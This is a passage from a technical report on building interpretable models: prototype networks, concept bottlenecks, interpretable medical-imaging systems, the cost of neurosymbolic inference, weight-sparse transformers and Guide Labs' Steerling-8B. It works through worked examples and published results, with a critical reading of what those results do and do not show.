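prediction for x = Σ wᵢ(x) yᵢ, with all wᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ(x) = 1.

The weights come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are after the network has turned each into a list of numbers. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third had the disease, the predicted risk is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, or 70 percent. A doctor can read those three files and judge whether the comparison makes sense. In this report's terms, the last step is traceable to training data.

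Listing the records behind a prediction explains it only if a few of them have most of the weight. One measure of this is the effective number of records, exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ), which is 2.8 in this example. If the weight were spread evenly over 10,000 patients, the effective number would be 10,000, and the list would not explain the prediction.

TabPFN-3's classifier now ends with a step of the same form. Prior Labs describes it as a soft search for nearest neighbours, in which six sets of attention weights each produce an average of the training labels and the model averages the six results. The company added the step to let the model handle up to 160 classes, not to make it readable. The version that predicts numbers instead ends in a conventional two-layer network that spreads probability over 5,000 ranges of values.

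Users still cannot see why two records count as similar. TabPFN-3 processes a record's columns, combines them into 512 numbers and runs those numbers through 24 more layers. None of these numbers has a labelled meaning. A doctor can see that the model compared a patient with a particular earlier case, but not whether it matched them on kidney function or on the ward where a nurse filled in the form.

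The weights also depend on the training labels, which the formula does not show. TabPFN-3 takes in the training labels at the start, and the training records influence one another in the later layers. Suppose a clerk finds that the first patient in the example never had the disease. According to the formula, correcting the label lowers the predicted risk from 70 to 20 percent. In a network built this way, the correction also changes the numbers that represent the other patients, and therefore the weights. The new prediction could differ from 20 percent, and the user would have to rerun the model to find it. With an EBM or a points table, by contrast, changing an input changes the score by exactly the amount shown in the curve or table.

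## Can interpretable architectures learn from images and physiological signals?

A network receives a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph of a bird as 150,528 numbers, none of which means anything alone. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, nearly every number changes while the bird stays the same. Waveforms have the same problem. Thirty seconds of a heart trace sampled 250 times a second contain 7,500 voltages, and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, shows in the spacing between beats.

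An interpretable model for images or physiological signals has to learn the units it uses to explain its predictions. In prototype networks these units are parts of training examples, and in concept bottlenecks they are named properties. Both designs use a conventional network, called the backbone, to turn the raw input into features, and the backbone itself remains uninterpretable.

### Prototype networks

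Most later designs build on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, demonstrated on 200 species of bird. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The backbone turns the photograph into a feature map, a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell holds a list of up to 512 numbers describing one region.
2. The network compares every cell z with each learned prototype p, a list of the same length, by computing the squared distance d = ‖z − p‖².
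3. It converts each distance to a similarity, log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant, and keeps the highest similarity anywhere on the grid.
4. It computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of these similarities, then converts the scores to probabilities.

One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head (squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31). Each species' score is a weighted sum of similarities, with weights that start at 1 for its own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Counting only these two prototypes, the clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and Brewer's sparrow scores 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. The full model has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all.

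Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong answers, pulls at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species. The third tunes the weights in the final sum.

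Projection lets the software show a user the actual patch behind a score, but it can lower accuracy because the first stage of training shaped the features around the prototypes as they were before projection. Chen and colleagues prove that this loss is limited when the prototypes move only a short distance. *ProtoSolo* (2025) nevertheless reports that ProtoPNet and its own network, which explains each decision with a single prototype, were both more accurate without projection. A developer who skips projection can still display the nearest training patch, but that patch only resembles the prototype used to calculate the score.

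### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the network in two. The first part, g, maps an image x to a list of concept scores. The second part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone. Each training image needs a label for the answer, y, and a label for each concept, cⱼ, so there are two losses. Joint training minimises their weighted sum over all training images:

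Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) ].

The first loss measures errors in the answer and the second measures errors in the concepts. If λ is close to zero, training does little to make each score match the concept it is named after. Developers can also train the two parts separately. In sequential training, f learns from the scores that g predicts, while in independent training it learns from the true concept labels.

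The bottleneck allows a person to correct a concept by hand. Suppose a much simplified model grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 3 as

severity = 0.2 + 0.6 × joint narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs.

For one X-ray, the network predicts 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, which gives a predicted severity of 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.8. A radiologist sees that the supposed spurs are a flaw in the image and sets the spur score to 0. The predicted severity falls to 0.8 without retraining.

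Koh's team tested the idea on 36,369 knee X-rays, using as concepts ten findings that radiologists use to assign the grade. The joint model's typical error was 0.418 grades, slightly better than the standard network's 0.441, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network. On the bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the joint model misidentified 19.9 percent of birds and the standard network 17.5 percent. Sequential and independent models got about 24 percent wrong. The concept models probably fell behind the standard network on birds because the attributes describe a bird only partly, whereas the ten findings nearly define the knee grade.

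The researchers simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded values. Correcting two of the ten knee findings cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten findings were corrected, because its second part had learned from true values, but it was slightly worse than the others without any corrections. In a joint model with λ at 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error, because the scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Corrections also helped less when f was linear, and the team could not explain why. The results for birds are optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and the team had given every bird of a species the same attributes.

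Concepts gave some protection against distribution shift. The team pasted each species onto one type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The joint model misidentified 48.2 percent of birds, compared with 62.7 percent for the standard network. Black wings occur in many species and so appear against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor shortcut for predicting them. An error rate of 48 percent is still far too high for practical use.

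### From birds to ImageNet

Early prototype networks did poorly on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) came close to the accuracy of opaque models by leaving a trained backbone unchanged and replacing only the last step. It first learns a codebook, a fixed set of typical feature lists, without labels. As a rule of thumb, the codebook has ten entries per category, which would be 10,000 for ImageNet. The model then scores how strongly each entry appears anywhere in the image and adds the scores using no negative weights, so an entry can only count in favour of a category.

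| Data | Backbone | Opaque accuracy | ProtoQuant accuracy | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% | +16% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% | +8% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 80.70% | 80.13% | +3% |
| Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% | +7% |
| Cars | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.4% | 92.6% | −3% |

This is progress, since an earlier method, InfoDisent, lost 13 points on ResNet-50. The smallest gap on ImageNet slightly favors the method, because the team adapted the opaque ViT-B/16 for the comparison. The usual version reaches 81.07 percent.

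These accuracies also depend on long explanations. In a test on the birds, the model reached 87.76 percent with the whole codebook. When the team kept only the ten most heavily weighted prototypes for each species, accuracy fell to 67.21 percent, and retraining the shortened model raised it to 86.07 percent. The retrained model's explanations are short enough to read, but it makes about 20 percent more errors on birds than the opaque network. The gap of less than one point in the table is for the model with the whole codebook, which few people could check.

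On smaller collections, a prototype network can even outperform its opaque counterpart. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reserves a few fixed directions in the feature space for each class before training. These directions compete for every region of the image, which discourages two of them from representing the same part. The network trains in one stage, without ProtoPNet's additional penalties. On five collections of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers, OPAL consistently outperformed ordinary networks with the same backbones. A user can see which regions of a new photograph produced the score. But OPAL does not project its directions onto training patches, so the user has to look at several examples to work out what each direction represents.

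### Concepts without human labels

The bird data needed 112 labels for each of 11,788 photographs, or 1.3 million in total. Few projects can collect that many, so developers now usually generate concepts automatically. A language model receives the class names and lists properties that might distinguish them, such as "curved beak". A vision-language model, trained on captioned pictures, then scores how well each phrase fits each image, and these scores replace the human labels.

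The procedure can produce a concept layer that has no influence on the answer. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to designs in which both steps are linear. If f(x) now stands for the image's features, the concept scores are W₁f(x) and the class scores are W₂W₁f(x). The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, and given enough concepts, training can choose W₂ to make that product almost any matrix it needs, whatever the concepts are called. The team replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, and the models still scored over 85 percent on a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

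To fix this, they put a nonlinear step inside the part that predicts concepts. The two matrices then no longer merge, and accuracy depends on which concepts the developer chose. They also train the final layer to imitate an opaque classifier, which narrows the accuracy gap. Neither change shows that a score named "curved beak" responds to curved beaks. That requires a separate test, because concept leakage can occur in nonlinear models too.

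A list written from class names alone can also miss what the pictures contain. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the fixed list with free-form text and reports competitive accuracy.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order and names the concepts last. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites features as combinations of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The patterns are unnamed candidate concepts. An opaque model trained on the same features acts as a teacher. In each round, the method finds the images on which the concept model differs most from the teacher and locates the regions that influenced only the teacher's output. It then adds to the concept model the pattern active in those regions that best accounts for the remaining difference.

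The final list often has only a few dozen concepts, few enough for a person to check. Software can propose names for the concepts and test them on edited images, such as by changing an object's colour to see whether a concept responds to colour or shape. The model was nearly as accurate as its teacher while using about a tenth as many concepts as other methods that need no annotation. The image tests covered between 7 and 102 classes and included one set of skin lesions, but not the full ImageNet. A well-named concept can still predict the answer for a bad reason, so Stammer's team recommends that people check the list against what they know of the subject.

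### The Duke mammography network

Medical images are harder to learn from because there are few of them and the relevant detail is often small. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built a network at Duke University to assess masses that a radiologist has already found on a mammogram. It works like a concept bottleneck made of prototypes. It first classifies the edge of the mass, called the margin, as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (spiky). It then computes the probability of cancer using only the three margin scores.

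The team collected 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients. They excluded 579 masses with obscured margins, which give little information about cancer, and 41 of a rare type. This removed over half of the data and left 516 images, including 78 in the test set.

An ordinary ProtoPNet was highly accurate on held-out images but relied on medically irrelevant regions. A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and the team added a penalty for any similarity to a prototype outside the marked area. On the other training images, the penalty applied outside the box around the lesion. The team also had the network average the nine cells of the 14 by 14 feature map that best match a prototype, instead of using only the best one. This made training more stable. The final model has only 11 prototypes.

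| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 (opaque) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for type of margin | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Strongest activation inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Strongest activation on the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |
| AUC for cancer | 0.84 | not given | 0.87 |

IAIA-BL uses VGG-16 as its backbone, so the two models are closely comparable. VGG-16's activation figures come from two post-hoc methods. The models tie on margins, since with 78 test images the 95 percent interval for IAIA-BL's AUC runs from 0.905 to 0.996. One radiologist supplied the margin labels, so the AUC measures agreement with that person. IAIA-BL's clearest gain is in which parts of the image it uses as evidence. Thirty marked images were enough to move nearly all of its strongest activation inside the lesion, but 59 percent of that activation still lay outside the marked part of the margin.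 The follow-up paper *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024) reports that prototypes often covered more than the margin or even the entire lesion. The newer model uses features at several scales to pick out finer detail.

The step from margin to cancer is short enough to write out:

log-odds of cancer = (−16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated − 155) / 100.

A ten-point increase in the spiculated score adds 0.6 to the log-odds of cancer, which nearly doubles the odds. A ten-point increase in the circumscribed score subtracts 1.6 from the log-odds, which divides the odds by about five. The team trained this step last and separately, so the cancer labels could not distort the margin scores.

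Restricting the evidence to the margin may have reduced accuracy somewhat. The opaque network had an AUC of 0.87 for cancer, and radiologists estimating the probability reached 0.91, though they had more information than the model and used ordinary computer monitors. The intervals overlap, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A more accurate probability might not help much anyway, because doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 2 percent, whether it is 5 percent or 95. For this reason Barnett and colleagues present the system as an aid that describes the margin, and a radiologist can check and overrule its description.

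### Clinical images with missing concepts

Hospitals rarely have a full set of concept labels outside research projects. A child with suspected appendicitis may have several ultrasound images taken from different angles, and any one image may not show every finding. *Explore, Support, and Interact* (Marcinkevičs, 2024), a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, develops a multiview concept bottleneck for such cases. The network combines features from all of a patient's images before predicting the concepts.

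An extension deals with findings that affect the diagnosis but nobody recorded. The network learns some unnamed features alongside the named concepts, and an additional penalty discourages these features from repeating what the named concepts contain. Without the penalty, an unnamed feature could duplicate a finding, and a doctor's correction of that finding would have little effect. The extension lets the model use evidence missing from the concept list, but doctors cannot read or correct the unnamed features, and the named concepts explain less of the diagnosis as it depends more on those features.

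Marcinkevičs also considers hospitals that already use an opaque classifier, with chest X-rays as the clinical example. A small model called a probe can read a concept from a network's internal activations, but Koh's team had objected that even if the probe works well, nobody knows how to change the activations so that only that concept changes. In the thesis, Marcinkevičs proposes finding the smallest edit to the activations that makes the probe's output match the doctor's correction, then running the rest of the network on the edited activations.

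Editing a standard network through a probe requires concept labels only for the data used to train the probe, but the probe's mistakes carry over to the edits. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that probes on a standard network had an average concept error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for a concept bottleneck model. If two findings usually occur together, an edit meant for one may also alter the other. Marcinkevičs describes the results on biomedical data as proofs of concept.

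### Physiological signals

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Medical Applications* (Guo, 2026), a Duke dissertation, uses different units of explanation for different signals. Movement often corrupts the readings of wearable heart monitors. SegMADe marks the corrupted stretches so that later analysis can exclude them and a person can check each mark against the trace. A second method, SiamAF, addresses atrial fibrillation by learning features based on physiology. Guo reports that it remains reliable across patients and sensors. Its learned features are harder to check by eye than marked stretches of signal.

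Guo's model compares each new recording of brain activity in intensive care with earlier cases, much as ProtoPNet compares birds, and matches expert performance. Its explanations are harder to use than ProtoPNet's because only a trained reader can tell whether two brain recordings are similar in a way that matters, whereas almost anyone can judge whether two birds' heads look alike.

### MNIST-addition and the cost of exact inference

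Neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules, face a different barrier, computing time. In MNIST-addition, the standard small example, the network receives images of handwritten digits that form two numbers and is trained only on their sum, such as 3916 for 1720 + 2196. For each image, the network assigns a probability to each of the ten digits, and the rules of addition determine which combinations of digits give the correct sum.

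With two single digits and a sum of 3, the probability of the label is

p₁(0)p₂(3) + p₁(1)p₂(2) + p₁(2)p₂(1) + p₁(3)p₂(0).

Raising this probability teaches the network to read digits that nobody has labelled. Two four-digit numbers have 100 million possible combinations of digits, and in 3,917 of them the numbers add up to 3916. Adding column by column shortens the calculation, but many sets of rules have no such shortcut.

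*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) studies the general problem of adding up the probabilities of all true-or-false assignments that satisfy a set of rules. Thirty variables already have over a billion assignments. Computing the sum exactly is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-hard search for the smallest accurate tree. Even estimating it to within a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard. The same results apply to the gradients of this sum, which training needs.

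One way to approximate exact inference is to draw digits at random from the network's probabilities and check whether they fit the label. An untrained network's guesses are close to uniform, so only about one draw in 25,500 would add up to 3916, and the others provide no signal to learn from. In an experiment with four-digit numbers, gradients estimated this way were useless at first and became accurate after about 700 training steps, when the network's predictions had become confident. But the network was trained with exact inference during those steps. Maene and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, sampling works only once the network already predicts nearly all the variables correctly.

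Faster methods make the reasoning itself less accurate. One considers only the few most probable ways of satisfying the rules. Another, based on fuzzy logic, multiplies the probabilities of the rules as if they were independent. For example, suppose the rules are "a or b" and "c or not b", and a, b and c have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. The rules hold with probabilities 0.55 and 0.925, and multiplying these gives 0.509. The exact probability that both hold is 0.475, which differs because both rules involve b. A system trained with this approximation still displays the correct rules, but its network has learned from a distorted version of them.

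The distortion varies with the rules. Maene's team measured how closely the direction of each method's gradient matched the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The fuzzy method scored 0.92 on a set of traffic rules for self-driving cars, but only 0.54 to 0.64 on problems from competitions for counting programs. The team's own method, which samples only assignments that satisfy the rules, scored 0.96 on the traffic rules and 0.72 to 0.82 on the competition problems. But it relies on a logic solver, and none of the solver-based approximations could compute a gradient for every problem within five minutes each. In another test, on 33 easier problems that exact programs could solve, none of the fast approximations could reliably train a model to satisfy the rules.

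## Can large language models be built to be interpretable?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next or fill a gap. It writes by predicting repeatedly. Rudin notes that it is unclear what it would mean for such a model to be interpretable. Unlike a points table, which has a single output to explain, a language model may choose among 100,000 tokens at each step, and anything earlier in the text can affect the choice.

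Two companies have built models around different meanings of "interpretable". OpenAI trained small models in which a person can trace a behaviour through individual weights. Guide Labs trained a much larger model that divides each prediction into contributions from concepts, some of them named, but the computation that detects the concepts is still opaque.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called channels, and updates the list in a series of layers. Attention layers copy information from one token to another. The other layers, called MLPs, combine the channels of a single token using simple units called neurons. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron connects to every channel, and most neurons respond to unrelated things. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the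 network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made this spreading harder by removing most of the connections. After every training step, their program keeps the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix holds 0.80, −0.45, 0.06 and −0.02 and the limit is two weights, the last two become zero. A weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. The limit shrinks gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is left.

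The models typically had eight layers and learned from Python code that other OpenAI models had written. The team devised 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. A pruning program learns which neurons and channels the task doesn't need and freezes each at its average value over the training data. It stops when the loss on the task reaches 0.15. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right token, so 0.15 corresponds to about 86 percent. When they compared a sparse and a dense model with the same overall loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth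 as many connections. When they froze only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, the model did the task badly.

### Two circuits

The circuit for closing quotes has nine connections and works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP examine each token. One, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of opening quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
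2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer looks for earlier tokens on which the detector is active.
3. The head copies the value of the second neuron from there, and the sign of that value determines which quote the model writes.

An attention head weights each token in proportion to e^s, where s measures how well the token matches the head's query. Suppose the opening quote has s = 5 and 19 other tokens have s = 0. The quote then gets a weight of 148 / (148 + 19), or 89 percent. If the second neuron's value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head copies +0.89 or −0.89.

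In the bracket task, the model must close a Python list with one square bracket or, if it is a list inside a list, with two. A programmer would count the open brackets. The model marks each opening bracket, and an attention head then averages those marks over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This method works on short lists but fails in two predictable ways. The numbers here are invented, with a threshold of 0.15:

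| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One, correct |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two, correct |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One, wrong |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 14 | 0.21 | Two, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them in the full, unpruned model. These correct predictions are good evidence that the explanation is faithful, because they concerned inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, and a high score on short lists would not have revealed the problem.

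Reading each circuit took one researcher about a day, and the team chose the three it read because they looked simple. The components of the quote circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person might have found it without knowing the task. The bracket circuit's channels have 283 such connections, and the simplified description leaves out other components that have 1,217 more. The team had to remove redundant parts by hand and rescale others to compensate. Freezing the unused parts at their average values is also a lenient test. The circuits did much worse when the team set those parts to values taken from other texts.

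### What do single weights do?

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for descriptions of individual weights that hold across all of a model's training text. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules describing those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

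To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004, and that restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.00005. The rule then recovers 87.5 percent of the weight's effect. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75 percent of the effect, restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25 percent, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

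| Model | Weights with a rule that passes on the text used to write it | Weights with a rule that passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture. The sparse one has about six times as many weights with a reliable description. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, but the strictest test supports only 10 to 15 percent.

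About 85 percent of the surviving weights in OpenAI's model have no short description that passes. Some of them may do something sensible that the rules cannot easily express, such as responding to any token inside an open string. The pass rate is higher for weights with large effects, at about a quarter. Even a perfect rule would describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

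### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Most of their weights are zero, but this saves little computation on current hardware because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A sparse model's scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so the fast units mostly multiply by zero. Gao's team expects better software to help, but expects sparse models never to be as efficient as dense ones.

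The team has also been unable to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Within that range, adding channels while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed made the models both more accurate and easier to interpret. The team hopes to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At 100 to 1,000 times that compute, a sparse equivalent would need between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

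An option that needs less compute is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two side by side with "bridges", small translators that convert the channels of one model into those of the other before every layer. They trained the bridges so that a run starting in one model and finishing in the other would still give the dense model's predictions. In a test with four-layer models, they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model from double to single and carried the change across a bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

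These are preliminary results on tiny models. If bridges work on larger ones, developers could train a sparse partner only on the behaviour they are worried about, such as deception, using a fraction of the compute needed to cover everything a model does. The circuits would describe the sparse partner, so someone would still have to show that the dense model computes the same thing.

### How Steerling-8B divides a prediction

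In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs announced a model with eight billion weights that can trace any token it writes to the preceding text, to concepts and to training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built it. The design adapts the concept bottleneck to a model that writes text.

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for a general language model, so the team made one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million different tags, and the team merged these into more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad topics to tones of voice. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data. In a blind pilot study, people saw the words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names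 written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar but wrong concepts.

Steerling generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts out blank, and the model fills in the tokens it is most confident about first. Because the model was trained to fill in blanks, blanking out a word in a prompt is a reasonable way to test whether that word mattered. If a model had never seen blanks in training, its output might change only because the input was unfamiliar.

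The concept layer comes between the transformer and the final prediction. At each position, the transformer produces a list of numbers h, which the concept layer splits into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

Here kᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 for named concept i, and Kᵢ is the list of numbers that represents that concept. The second sum covers about 100,000 unnamed concepts in the same way, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is what remains. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position.

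Each possible token y has its own list of numbers, W_y. Multiplying h and W_y entry by entry and adding the results, written h·W_y, gives the token's logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. This operation distributes over sums, so the logit splits in the same way:

logit(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y.

Suppose the text reads "The judge sentenced him to thirty", and consider two possible next tokens. The numbers are invented.

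| Part | "years" | "days" |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentencing, score 0.8 | 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.2 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 |
| Lengths of time, score 0.5 | 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
| Other named concepts | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Unnamed concepts | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Residual | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Logit | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The difference of 2.0 makes "years" e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "days". The concept of lengths of time adds the same amount to both logits, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two words. If someone sets the score for criminal sentencing to zero and changes nothing else, both logits become 4.8 and the words become equally likely. Anyone can calculate this exactly from the table without running the model again.

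The split is exact because the team defined the residual, ε, as h minus the two sums. The three parts would therefore add up to h even if every concept were meaningless. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could rely mostly on the residual, making the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They try to prevent this through training.

One training penalty makes the named scores match the labels. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its scores across the passage. If a concept scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three blanks, the chance that at least one blank expresses it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, and training pushes this towards 1 if the passage has the label. Another penalty makes the unnamed concepts account for what the named ones miss, which shrinks the residual. A third penalizes overlap between the information in the named and unnamed parts. Training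 also randomly drops parts of the residual so the model cannot rely on it too heavily.

### Does the cost grow with size?

Guide Labs argues that interpretability does not become more expensive as models grow. To test this, the team trained four families of models: ordinary left-to-right models, ordinary blank-filling models, and a version of each with the concept layer. The amount of computation varied by three orders of magnitude. For each family, the team fitted the standard formula

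loss = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β,

where P is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

The fit to the small interpretable models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling. The actual loss was 2.72, so Steerling gives the right token about 10 percent less probability than predicted. A straight-line fit did much worse, predicting 2.25. These results show only that the loss of interpretable models is fairly predictable. Measuring how much interpretability worsens the loss requires comparing them with the ordinary models.

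That comparison looks favourable at first. Among the best models for each amount of computation C, loss falls roughly as C^(−a). In left-to-right models, a is 0.060 without the concept layer and 0.070 with it. In blank-filling models, the values are 0.053 and 0.072. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a small, fixed offset, but a fixed difference in exponents makes the gap in loss change with scale. A thousandfold increase in computation would lower the interpretable blank-filling model's loss by about 12 percent relative to the ordinary one's. Taken literally, these exponents imply that interpretable models are catching up and would eventually overtake ordinary ones.

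The smallest models probably create much of this trend. The list of concepts is the same size in every model, so a transformer with ten million weights needs a concept layer with about 80 million more, or 89 percent of the total weights. At Steerling's size, the layer's share is 4 percent. The small interpretable models therefore spend most of their computation on the concept layer and have an unusually high loss. As models grow, the layer's share shrinks and the loss falls quickly, but this source of improvement must end once the share is negligible. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this bias makes their exponents too steep.

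The estimates of L∞ have the same problem. For blank-filling models, the estimate is 2.66 without the concept layer and 1.94 with it, as if the added constraints made the model much better at predicting text in the limit of scale. The 90 percent intervals are 1.95 to 2.84 without the layer and 0.14 to 2.47 with it, so the data hardly determine which value is lower. The results fit the claim that the layer's harm to prediction doesn't grow with model size, but they would also fit harm that appears only in larger models. A direct test would be to train an eight-billion-weight model without the concept layer on the same data as Steerling. Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with other organisations' models.

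| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Exam questions (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling scores about 11 percent lower, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap is wider among versions trained to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averages 33.6 and five of the other models average 45.4, so Steerling scores 26 percent lower.

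The models also differ in data and training, so neither gap isolates the effect of interpretability on performance. Guide Labs blames some of Steerling's weakness on mistakes unrelated to the concept layer. Steerling's main training run used too little mathematics and code, and towards the end it blanked out so much text that scores on exam questions fell. A shorter second run with better settings raised the MMLU score by 17 points.

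### Are the larger models easier to understand?

Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale. They use four metrics, and all four improved with computation in both interpretable families. These are the predictions for Steerling from the smaller models, using computation alone, and the actual results:

| Metric | What it measures | Better when | Predicted | Actual |
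|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Errors in detecting named concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Overlap between named and unnamed parts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Share of the logit outside the residual | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | Match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours, rated from 1 to 5 by a language model | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

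Steerling's independence loss was better than the first fit predicted, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second fit, which treats model size and training data separately. After Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, the loss rose to 2.86, so the named and unnamed parts overlap more in the version that people would talk to. Concept contribution and alignment rose slightly, to 0.893 and 3.81.

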